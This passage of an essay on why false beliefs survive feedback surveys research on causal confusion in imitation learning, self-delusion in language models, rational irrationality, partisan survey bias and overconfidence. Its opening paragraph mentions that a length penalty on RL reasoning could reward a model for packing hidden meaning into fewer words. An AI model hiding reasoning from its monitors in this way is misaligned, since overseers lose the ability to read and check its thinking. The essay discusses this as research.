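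A length penalty would probably remove most of the rest, but *Vestigial reasoning in RL* advises against one because it would also reward the model for packing hidden meaning into fewer words. Yu and colleagues tried other remedies. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become useless, they first showed the model good reasoning written by a stronger model, without the answers. With 64 examples, the importance score ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05. Accuracy stalled at about 30 percent without examples and reached 50 to 63 percent with more of them. So the empty reasoning did harm, because the model never found useful reasoning to replace it. A direct bonus for reasoning that affected the answer also raised the importance score, without reducing accuracy.

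### The car that brakes because its brake light is on

A system can learn a false cause by imitation, without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named this problem and gave its standard example. Two neural networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver, by predicting the driver's actions from camera images. One network's images show the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's images are the same, but with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions in the recordings well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other relies on the light, which comes on only after the car brakes, so it doesn't brake in time.

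Suppose the recordings contain ten frames a second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds. A network that copies the state of the brake light will be right on 49 out of 50 frames, or 98 percent, without ever starting to brake on its own. This works on recordings because the human driver turns the light on at the right moments. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light, and the correlation no longer helps. This change between the situations a system trained on and those it now encounters is called a distribution shift.

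Extra information made the network worse because it contained a shortcut. de Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, and in Pong the one with the extra number predicted them better. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely.

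They found the same pattern in earlier results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

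The network with the better predictions crashed almost twice as often. Its developers could not have found this out by testing it on more recordings.

### Finding the real causes by intervention

Statistical methods can sometimes separate causes from correlations in recorded data, but the standard method failed in MountainCar, a simulated driving task. It tests whether a feature, such as the car's position, still helps predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. Because those already determine the position, including it improves the prediction very little, and the result wrongly suggests that the expert ignores position.

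de Haan and colleagues therefore had the system experiment. They first trained one network that could act on any subset of the features it saw, ignoring the rest. Then they tried different subsets in the real task and compared total rewards. Pong has 30 features in their setup and so more than a billion possible subsets, but they estimated the contribution of each feature separately, which needed far fewer trials. A version that used the brake light would score badly whenever it drove, and the method would learn to leave the light out.

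On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trials were enough to identify the true causes. A rival method needed about 1,500 trials to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the trials helped the network do as well as one that had never seen the extra number. A second version asked the expert about the situations where the subsets disagreed most. It worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. Both versions also depended on having separate features to choose from, and performance got worse when the researchers mixed MountainCar's three features together.

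Later remedies collect information from the demonstrators that the recordings lack. GABRIL, a 2025 method, records where people look while they demonstrate a task and trains the network to attend to the same places. CIVIL, from the same year, lets demonstrators use physical markers and verbal descriptions to point out what matters. How well these methods work depends on how accurately the person's gaze or explanation identifies the real causes.

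Reality can correct causal confusion only after the system acts and something detects the result. Agents have an advantage over imitators when they learn from the results of their own actions, but those actions also put them at risk of self-confirming beliefs.

### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

Imitation causes a related error in models that generate long sequences. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind called it a delusion in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, including those it wrote itself. In its training data, an expert's action reveals something about what the expert knew. The model may draw the same conclusion from its own action, even though that action provides no such evidence.

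Suppose half of the patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection. Doctors see a lab test that doesn't appear in the written record, and they prescribe antibiotics to 95 percent of the bacterial patients and 5 percent of the others. A model that imitates the records can't see the test, so it will prescribe antibiotics half the time, more or less at random. It then treats its own prescription as if a doctor had written it and becomes 95 percent confident that the infection is bacterial, although the true chance is still 50 percent.

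Now the patient fails to improve, which is four times as likely if the infection isn't bacterial. The chance of a bacterial infection should fall to 20 percent, but the model's estimate falls only to 83 percent, so it will probably continue the treatment. The model weighed the evidence correctly, but it started from a confidence that it had generated itself.

The remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, meaning choices that provide no evidence about the hidden facts, and to learn only from their results. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach this. The model acts, an expert says what the right action would have been, and the training procedure scores the model against the expert's answer. Reinforcement learning can also help, because it exposes the model to the consequences of prescriptions it wrote without the test. Neither method guarantees that the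 model will keep treating its actions as interventions in situations unlike its training.

### What an agent that adapts must have learned

All these errors come from relying on correlations, and a system that stopped working whenever correlations changed would not be very capable. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also of DeepMind, formalized this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They prove that an agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that the model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become perfect.

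"Learned" here means that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the commuter carries her umbrella whenever she puts the chance of rain above 0.2. If she is told that a machine will keep the day dry with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone, her estimate of the chance of rain falls from *r* to (1 − *q*)*r*. If she stops carrying the umbrella when *q* reaches one third, then two thirds of *r* must equal 0.2, so *r* is 0.3. Her choices also reveal her causal beliefs. If she normally consults a barometer but ignores it when she hears that someone has moved the needle by hand, she knows that the needle doesn't make it rain. The network that brakes when its light is on would fail the equivalent test if someone disconnected the bulb.

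The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know which shift has occurred, and the shifts must include interventions on all the variables that matter. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The agent's decision must also not alter the variables that determine its payoff, which excludes most of the tasks people want agents for.

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, 2025) considers agents that change their surroundings while pursuing goals that take many steps. Suppose an agent will try an action 100 times and must commit at the start to one of two goals, either that the action succeeds more than *k* times or that it succeeds at most *k* times. An agent that knows the chance of success is 30 percent will choose the first goal when *k* is 29 and the second when *k* is 30. An observer can therefore work out the agent's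 estimate by varying *k* and seeing where its choice switches. The paper proves that any agent reliable enough at such goals must contain an accurate model of how its actions change the world, and that the model must be more accurate the longer the goals it can handle. An agent that only pursues the next step needn't contain such a model.

This second result assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails in an environment where mistakes can be fatal.

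Both theorems show what an agent must have learned if it adapts this well. They don't show that training will produce such an agent. A system that handles most shifts but fails badly on a few can still be confused about the causes involved in those few.

Even an agent that meets the conditions can keep some false beliefs. The 2024 theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's payoff, so it doesn't rule out false beliefs about other variables. The 2025 theorem does little to rule out false beliefs about rare events. Over 100 tries, an agent would make the same choice whether it put an event's chance at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The better choice would differ only over about 700 tries or more.

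Harmless rituals are also not ruled out, because both theorems measure how much an agent loses by its decisions. A robot cook that tapped the oven door twice before every loaf would lose nothing by it. It could keep tapping even if its choices in other situations revealed a perfectly accurate model of baking, in which tapping does nothing.

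## Beliefs people keep because being wrong costs them nothing

People gain something from many of their false beliefs, which can comfort them, flatter them or please their friends. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001), the economist Bryan Caplan treats error as a good that people consume. He argues that people hold more of these beliefs when mistakes harm them less, a pattern he calls rational irrationality. On his account, the evidence is often available and people could revise their beliefs, but they have no reason to bother.

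### Why ignorance isn't enough

Caplan proposed his idea as a rival to rational ignorance, an older explanation of political error. His *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* describes a voter who could spend an hour studying politicians' records and so pick a candidate whose policies would be worth $100 more to her. She gets the $100 only if her vote decides the election, so the hour is worth $100 times a probability close to zero, and she does better to spend it on something else.

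Ignorance of this kind needn't lead to bad policy, because random mistakes cancel out, an effect economists call the miracle of aggregation. Suppose that in an electorate of a million, 900,000 people vote by tossing a coin. The tosses will typically favor one of the two candidates by only about 950 votes. If the 100,000 informed voters split 51 to 49, their favorite leads by 2,000 votes among them and wins the election about 98 percent of the time.

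Caplan is interested in mistakes that lean in one direction. In a 1996 survey, 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans answered the same 37 questions, and the two groups differed significantly on 34. For example, 89 percent of the economists attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26 percent of the public. The public was also much more pessimistic about foreign trade. Caplan adds that people who know little about a subject ought to be unsure of their views, but passionate opponents of free trade can rarely explain the main argument for it.

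This evidence depends on the economists being right. Caplan checked whether their incomes or politics could explain their answers, and found that well-paid non-economists with secure jobs thought like the rest of the public. He accepts that economists could be wrong for some other reason.

An error that many people share needn't be a pleasant one. A visual illusion fools nearly everyone in the same direction, and nobody enjoys it. When imports close a factory, people see the closure on the news but not the slightly lower prices that millions of shoppers pay. Someone who judged trade by what she had seen would underrate it without wanting to. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, a critique of Caplan, attributes the public's mistakes to this kind of unchosen ignorance.

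### The price of a mistaken vote

Caplan's own explanation is that people reason less carefully when they have less at stake. He draws this as a demand curve for irrationality, on which people are more irrational the less they lose by it. A surgeon might like to believe that he operates just as well when drunk, but acting on that belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients. The same surgeon can vote based on bad economics and suffer no consequences.

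Suppose the better of two policies is worth $10,000 to a voter, and she has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the worse policy costs her, on average,

$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. If believing in the worse policy gives her pleasure worth $10, she comes out ahead. If she were choosing a private contract with the same $10,000 at stake, the mistake would cost her a thousand times what the belief was worth. But if most voters find the same belief equally pleasant, the worse policy wins, and each of them loses $10,000 in exchange for $10 of pleasure.

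This voter might also refuse free evidence, because learning the truth would gain her a tenth of a cent from voting better and lose her the $10 of pleasure. Good's theorem about free information doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how well an agent's choices turn out. Her refusal would fit Caplan's observation that people often treat evidence about their political beliefs as a threat. The cook who has the wrong date for her oven's factory would accept a correction without complaint, because she gets no pleasure from the date.

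A person apparently has to know that a belief is false before she can weigh the consequences of holding it. Caplan says only that people understand the trade-off "on some level", and his critics object that he has no evidence that voters err knowingly. A weaker version of the model avoids this problem by assuming only that people sense how much depends on their answer to a question. A surgeon can then think harder about what happens in the operating room than about tariffs, even if he doesn't know the right answers beforehand.

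How much a mistaken vote costs the voter also depends on how much she cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million citizens, a mistaken vote costs them $300,000 on average. A voter who valued a stranger's dollar at just a tenth of a cent would count that as a $300 loss, far more than her $10 of pleasure. The model therefore works only if voters are almost perfectly selfish or don't take account of a loss they will never see. The second assumption is more plausible. Her vote decides only one in 10 million such elections, so even a generous voter gets no feedback that would lead her to reconsider.

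### Paying people to answer correctly

If Caplan is right, people should make fewer political errors when errors cost them money. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested this by paying people for correct answers. The study asked Democrats and Republicans about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and scored each answer on a scale from most favorable to Democrats to most favorable to Republicans. The partisan gap was the difference between the two parties' average scores.

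In the first experiment, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a gift certificate, worth roughly 17 cents on average. The gap shrank from 12 percent of the scale to 5 percent. In the second, people received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and the gap shrank from 15 percent to 6 percent. Larger payments generally shrank the gap more.

Some participants in the second experiment could also earn a smaller sum for answering "don't know". At the highest rates, a correct answer paid $1 and "don't know" paid 33 cents, so a guess was worth making only if it had about a 1-in-3 chance of being right. People chose "don't know" 46 percent of the time when it earned money, compared with 15 percent when it earned nothing. The gap was 80 percent smaller than without payments, and at the highest rates it disappeared.

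Much of that further reduction occurred because the researchers scored "don't know" as a neutral answer. If 46 percent of answers move to the middle of the scale and the rest keep the gap of about 6, the overall gap becomes roughly 3, which matches the result. But the "don't know" answers also show that many people who would ordinarily have given a partisan answer knew they were guessing.

*Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviewed nine experiments that used money or other means to encourage accuracy. The partisan gap fell by at least half in six of them. Caplan was delighted by Bullock's results and wrote in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that the effects were large enough to surprise even him.

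Payment had a smaller effect in four experiments on political news with 3,364 Americans. Researchers offered up to $1 for telling true headlines from false ones, and partisan bias fell by about 30 percent, mainly because people accepted more true headlines that favored the other party. In the first experiment, people judged 38 percent of these headlines accurate without payment and 52 percent with it. Payment didn't clearly change how many false headlines they believed.

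Other experiments found that most of the partisan gap remained when people were paid. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people look for information before they answered. They concluded that insincere answers widened the gap "only modestly". Payment didn't change which sources people consulted, and those choices resembled their ordinary web browsing.

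*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* describes a similar experiment on COVID-19 with 1,447 Democrats and Republicans in July 2020. Each person chose one of five news reports to read and then answered a factual question. Without payment, the parties' rates of correct answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points. Offering 25 cents raised the share of correct answers by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and offering $1 raised it by 3 points. On other disputed subjects, such as climate change and voter fraud, the gap was 32 points and payment raised accuracy by 4 or 5 points.

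These results don't fit Caplan's theory well. People had much more to lose from errors about a deadly virus than about voter fraud, but the gap was nearly as large. The comparison is imperfect because some of the questions, such as whether the virus came from a laboratory, had little bearing on anyone's safety. But another question was about whether a drug works, and a false belief about that could harm a sick person. Erik Peterson himself said, in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), that divisions might shrink more on topics where errors had worse consequences.

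Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to check their beliefs only if they suspect they might be wrong. Someone who is certain of a false answer already expects to be paid for it, so she sees no reason to check.

### Whether people believed their answers

Another explanation for the experiments is that many respondents never held the false beliefs they reported. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took Bullock's results as evidence that people in such surveys give wrong answers they don't believe to support their side, as a fan might insist that a hopeless team will win. Researchers call this partisan cheerleading. If so, these respondents already had accurate beliefs, and payment only persuaded them to report them.

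Some people knowingly give wrong answers to surveys. Bullock and Lenz describe a survey that showed people unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which contained more people. Fifteen percent of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 2 percent of people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. Anyone could answer by looking, so the difference is hard to explain unless some Trump voters recognized the pictures and chose the wrong one on purpose.

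Most factual questions leave more room for honest error. A Republican who doesn't know what happened to unemployment under Obama may recall only the bad news. She may also sincerely try to work out the answer from her belief that Democrats usually manage the economy badly. Paying people for correct answers could reduce these errors by making them more honest or by making them think harder, so a smaller gap between the parties doesn't show which effect was responsible.

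One way to distinguish people who are cheering for their party from people who are ignorant is to look at accuracy. Those who are cheering already know the right answer, so paying them should produce more right answers as well as a smaller gap between the parties. Ignorant people who stop guessing in their party's favor would narrow the gap without knowing any more than before. Bullock and Lenz report that in one pair of experiments, payment raised accuracy in the first but not the second.

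In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) found more evidence of guessing. They asked people about nine disputed claims, including where Obama was born. In a format typical of commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their party. The gap fell to about 21 points when the researchers offered a "don't know" option and told people it was fine not to know. Counting only confident correct answers as knowledge cut the remaining gap by about half.

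But some false beliefs are sincere. In another experiment that Bullock and Lenz describe, researchers offered people a survey five minutes shorter if they denied that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42 percent of those who got the offer still said he was, compared with 44 percent of those who didn't. Partisans also act on some of what they say. American parents, for instance, seem to vaccinate their children more readily when their own party holds the presidency.

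The 2022 review *Expressive Survey Responding* argues that the early payment experiments mostly avoided the fiercest disputes, and that payment has the least effect on the issues that most divide the parties. It also argues that false political beliefs are often interchangeable. A voter who has to give up one reason for supporting her party can adopt another and keep voting the same way. If so, correcting her belief would have little effect on what she does, because the belief justified her loyalty but did not cause it.

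The payment experiments therefore support part of Caplan's model. People often give less biased answers when bias costs them even a few cents. But the experiments don't establish that those people held the false beliefs beforehand, and payment has the least effect on the beliefs that look most sincere.

### Beliefs that protect a person's standing

Caplan's voter enjoys her false belief. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, emphasizes a different benefit, keeping the respect of people who share the belief. He uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for reasoning that protects the beliefs expected of one's group.

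Suppose a mechanic lives in a small town where nearly everyone opposes gun control. If she is wrong about whether a gun ban would reduce crime, the effect of her vote costs her about a tenth of a cent. If she publicly supports a ban, she might lose customers worth $2,000 a year and some friends. She could say what they want to hear and privately believe otherwise, but then she would have to watch her words. It may be easier to agree with them sincerely.

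On this account, people could use intelligence to defend a false belief as well as to correct it. Any skill that helps the mechanic find flaws in unwelcome evidence is useful to her. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this idea with the more familiar one that people disagree about scientific questions because they don't understand the evidence well enough.

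They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of results from an imaginary study. In one version, the study tested a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who didn't | 107 | 21 |

The patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. About 75 percent of them improved (223 out of 298), compared with about 84 percent of the others (107 out of 128). The cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. In the remaining versions, the numbers were counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

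As expected, numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. When the same numbers were about gun control, answers became less accurate and split along political lines. People were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, by 45 percentage points among highly numerate people and 25 among people with low numeracy.

A simple model shows how this could happen. The tempting answer is always wrong, so people get the problem right only if they check the percentages and do the calculation correctly. Suppose they check 80 percent of the time when the tempting answer is unwelcome, and 40 percent of the time when they like it. If they calculate correctly with probability *q*, then they find the right answer with probability

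- 0.8*q* when the truth suits their politics
- 0.4*q* when it doesn't.

The difference between the chances of finding a welcome answer and an unwelcome one is 0.4*q*, so it grows with ability. Someone with a *q* of 0.25 finds the right answer 20 percent of the time when it is welcome and 10 percent when it isn't. At a *q* of 0.9, the figures are 72 and 36 percent. The more able person is more biased by this measure, but still finds the unwelcome truth more than three times as often as the less able person. Greater polarization among able people therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ability makes their false beliefs more secure.

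### What later studies found

The result became well known, but other researchers had trouble reproducing the part about numeracy. In a 2017 working paper, Kahan and Ellen Peters disputed early reports of failed replications, arguing that those studies were poor tests of the claim. Their objection is reasonable in principle, because the claim concerns a difference between two differences, and an estimate of that has about twice the standard error of a simple comparison in the same sample. If the effect is also half as large as the simple difference, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as many people.

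Later studies still didn't find greater polarization among more numerate people. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) used data about immigration policy. Participants again misread the numbers more often when the truth was unwelcome, but the most numerate were no more polarized than the rest. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), who fixed their methods in advance, did not find the effect either in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative American sample.

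The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Levi Spectre have raised a separate doubt about whether the effect requires motivation. People also check results that surprise them, whether or not they want them to be true. If the cook's thermometer read 20 degrees in a hot oven, she would look again, even though she had no stake in the answer.

Someone who is 90 percent sure that gun bans reduce crime, and who thinks that studies point in the right direction 80 percent of the time, should expect a study's table of results to show a reduction with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Suppose her first impression of such a table is right 70 percent of the time. If she thinks at first glance that it shows a reduction, she should be 87 percent confident that it does, and she might reasonably stop there. If she thinks it shows the opposite, she should be only 45 percent confident, so she has good reason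 to do the calculation. An opponent of gun control who reasoned the same way would do the calculation when the table seemed to show that bans reduce crime.

Both of them could want only the right answer. The skin cream doesn't rule this explanation out, because few people have strong expectations about an imaginary cream. Motivation could have shaped their initial opinions, but the experiment can't show that it affected how they read the table.

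The best-supported finding is that people are worse at reading numbers that contradict their politics. There is only weak evidence that this bias is stronger in people who are good with numbers, and the largest study found that numerical ability neither increased nor reduced it.

Greater ability may help people avoid false beliefs that depend more on general knowledge than on loyalty. In Caplan's survey data, the most educated members of the public disagreed with economists 77 percent as much as the average person did, and the least educated 133 percent as much. But education isn't the same as ability, and educated people may also hold different opinions because their friends expect them to.

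A brilliant economist has the same 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election as anyone else, so she has no more reason than her neighbors to check a belief she enjoys. If she became finance minister and had an even chance of settling the policy, the same mistake would cost her $5,000 on average. Caplan's model implies that she would then examine the belief more carefully, although people keep some self-serving beliefs even at great loss to themselves.

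## Self-serving beliefs that survive costly feedback

Workers' beliefs about their own ability are a good test of Caplan's model. Employers measure performance repeatedly and tie pay to it, so if feedback can correct wishful thinking anywhere, it should do so at work.

### Managers who see their ranking every quarter

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies 239 managers at a chain of food and beverage stores. Each manager runs one store and competes in a quarterly tournament based on profits, sales growth, an undercover shopper's rating and a regional manager's review. The median bonus is about 22 percent of base salary for the quarter, while the top fifth of managers receive 36 percent and the bottom fifth 13 percent. Every quarter, each manager receives a table of the full ranking and discusses the results with a senior manager.

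In late 2015, the researchers asked the managers which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and paid about $22 for a correct prediction. Forty-seven percent predicted too high and 17 percent too low. Bad luck could explain some of that, so the researchers also worked out which fifth each manager's previous results made most likely. Of the 77 managers with long enough records for this, 48 percent had predicted a better result than the most likely one, and 21 percent a worse one. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted correctly 35 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for newer managers.

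The managers also tried to recall their rank in an earlier tournament, whose results they had learned about two months before. An answer within ten places of the truth earned $1.50. Fifty-six percent remembered doing better than they had by more than ten places, and 24 percent remembered doing worse. On average, the managers remembered finishing more than 30 places higher than they had, in a chain of up to about 300 stores. Those at the very top remembered their rank well. Managers who remembered too good a rank were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident than others with similar results.

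A manager who looks overconfident may be reasonable, because she may know something that isn't in her record, such as that the café next door is about to close. Huffman and colleagues modelled managers who learn correctly from their results and also receive private hints, and let the hints take whatever form best fitted the predictions. The hints barely helped explain the managers' confidence, as 43 percent of the real managers were still more confident than the model implied and 25 percent were less confident. In a model where many managers learn from distorted memories, those figures were 24 and 23 percent. The researchers had improved the fit by assigning each manager to the type of learner that best matched her prediction, but the memory model did better than the others even without this step. The study can't show that flattering memories cause overconfidence, because a wish to think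 well of oneself could produce both.

A manager who drops from the top fifth to the next one loses about 8 percent of her base salary, whether or not she expected the drop. Overestimating her ranking costs her more only if it leads her to run the store worse, and the overconfident managers' later results were no worse overall than anyone else's. These managers saw evidence against their beliefs every quarter, but they may have lost little by keeping them, so the case is weaker evidence against the reality-correction argument than it first appears.

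Investors show a similar pattern. Fernbach and Walters (2021) recruited about 900 investors for three studies. In two of the studies, described in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, investors recalled the returns on their most important recent trades and then looked up the real figures. They tended to remember their returns as higher than they were. Those with the most flattering memories were also more overconfident and traded more often, which can lose money because trades have costs. The economist John Conlon notes that people who are wrong about the future are often wrong about the past in the same way, including about their own self-control.

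### How a careful learner stays wrong

Suppose a manager has a good quarter 40 percent of the time. She remembers every good quarter correctly but misremembers half of the bad ones as good. She will then remember 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent of her quarters as good.

After ten years, or 40 quarters, she has had 16 good quarters and 24 bad ones, but remembers 28 good and 12 bad. If she started out thinking every success rate equally likely, the correct estimate from her memories is (28 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 69 percent. The same calculation on her real record gives 17/42, or 40 percent. Reasoning correctly from what she remembers, she puts the chance that her true rate is below one half at less than 1 percent, and another ten years like these would make her more certain.

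Forgetting can mislead her too. If she forgot half of her bad quarters, she would remember 16 good quarters and 12 bad ones, and would estimate 17/30, or 57 percent. The investors showed both distortion and selective forgetting, and each was separately associated with overconfidence.

A manager who remembers half of her bad quarters as good ones could correct for this bias if she knew about it. If she remembers 70 percent of her quarters as good, the true rate is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 40 percent. In Huffman and colleagues' model, 40 percent of managers best fit the type who takes distorted memories at face value, 31 percent the type who allows for the distortion, and 29 percent the type who remembers accurately. A manager who allows for the distortion should eventually learn the truth if its size stays the same. If its size changes with her history, she may not know how much to subtract.

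This manager could meet all four conditions of correction when a bad result arrives. She sees the ranking, accepts that it reflects on her ability, and lowers her estimate. But as she forgets the result, the correction disappears. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found this pattern in an experiment on feedback. Good news had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of bad news faded. As Huffman and colleagues describe the experiment, participants remembered their feedback on a cognitive ability test accurately straight afterwards, but their memories were biased a month later.

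Rewarding people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias, which suggests that the fading depends partly on how much people have to gain from being right, as Caplan would expect. The experiment also complicates Soares's story about OpenMind, whose AI system learns to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely and never relapses. In people, such a correction can work and then wear off, so a test soon after the feedback would miss the relapse.

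### Errors that a month's income doesn't fix

Money can make people try harder, but they may still not know how to find the right answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student worked on one type of problem without a bonus, then on another with a bonus of $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

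In one problem, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers, and 9.6 percent of women without cancer also test positive. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about an 8 percent chance of having cancer. Most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is.

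Another problem showed four cards marked 3, 8, green and brown, and asked which ones to turn over to check that every even-numbered card is green on the back. The right answer is the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one. An easier version asked who in a bar might be breaking the rule against drinking under 18. Students also answered short trick questions, such as the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5, not 10.)

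| Problem | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Change with a $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Medical test and a similar problem, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 points |
| The same problems, in whole numbers with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Numbered cards | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Drinkers in a bar | 59% | +2.8 points |

Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40 percent longer on each problem, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. In another task, students first considered a figure near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number, and then estimated an unrelated quantity, such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Those who had considered the higher figure gave estimates about 30 points higher, whichever bonus they could earn. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and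 students with training in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25 percent with the small bonus and by another 25 percent with the large one.

When a larger bonus makes people more accurate, they could have done better before but didn't make the effort. Lack of effort seems to explain part of the trouble with the trick questions, since anyone who checks the tempting answer will find that a ball at 10 shillings and a bat at 110 come to 120. The medical problem needs a method that most of the students apparently didn't have, and spending more time didn't give them one. They may not have realized this, since they rated their confidence on these problems at 5.3 out of 7 on average.

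The students had no self-serving reason to get the mammogram problem wrong, so this experiment doesn't show how self-serving beliefs respond to very large payments. The students also attempted each problem only once, and repeated failures might have taught them more than the bonus did. But the results count against the idea that people will correct any error once it becomes expensive enough. Yudkowsky's argument requires reality to correct a faulty way of learning from evidence as well as individual false beliefs, and an incentive alone rarely corrected the way the students learned from evidence here.

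### Whether evolution favored some false beliefs

If false beliefs reduce an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, natural selection should have favored minds that avoid them. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett started from this idea in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) and looked for exceptions. They divided false beliefs into those that come from a breakdown, such as delusions, and those that a healthy mind produces.

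Most false beliefs of the second sort are a tolerable result of limited design. A pocket calculator may work out 10 ÷ 3 × 3 as 9.999999 because its makers accepted a small rounding error. Similarly, a straight stick looks bent in water because human vision doesn't correct for refraction. McKay and Dennett asked whether evolution favored any false beliefs because it was useful for them to be false, rather than merely tolerating them.

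They set three strict tests. The belief must have helped people systematically in the evolutionary past, not just through occasional luck. It must be a real belief, not only a policy of acting cautiously. And the belief itself must have been useful, not merely a by-product of something useful. A car mirror that makes objects look farther away fails the last test, because the distortion is only a by-product of the wider view that drivers want.

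McKay and Dennett also imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night so its owner gets up in time. This clock comes closer to passing, but it stops working once the owner learns to subtract ten minutes. The manager who corrects for her flattering memory is in the same position.

McKay and Dennett concluded that the only adaptive false beliefs among the candidates they considered are positive illusions, which are unrealistically favorable views of oneself and one's prospects. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, their reply to commentaries, they report that some commentators saw no convincing evidence for any useful false beliefs, while others thought such beliefs were obviously widespread. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, pointed out that people acquire most of their false beliefs from others, and argued that few if any of those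 are adaptations.

### Caution without a false belief

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000 to explain why some biases could be useful. When one kind of mistake is much worse than its opposite, natural selection should favor minds that lean toward the less harmful mistake. A mouse that flees from rustling leaves fits this theory, but it can flee without holding a false belief.

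Suppose a cook finds a wild mushroom that has a 10 percent chance of being poisonous. A safe meal is worth 1 unit to her, and poisoning would do her 99 units of harm. Eating the mushroom is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9 units on average, so she should throw it away. She would also throw it away if she falsely believed that all wild mushrooms are poisonous, so the false belief keeps her as safe as the accurate one.

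Now suppose she is lost and starving, and a safe meal is worth 20 units. Eating the mushroom is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 99 = 8.1 units on average. She will eat it if she knows the true odds, but she will go hungry if she thinks all wild mushrooms are poisonous. A false belief can at best match a good rule for acting on accurate probabilities, and it does worse when circumstances change. McKay and Dennett therefore require a useful false belief to be more than a cautious policy.

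The objection loses some force if a mind can't adjust its policy separately from its beliefs. A simple animal might have no way to represent a 10 percent risk, so treating every mushroom as poisonous could be the best it can do. A mind able to keep track of probabilities wouldn't have this design limit.

### When overconfidence wins contests

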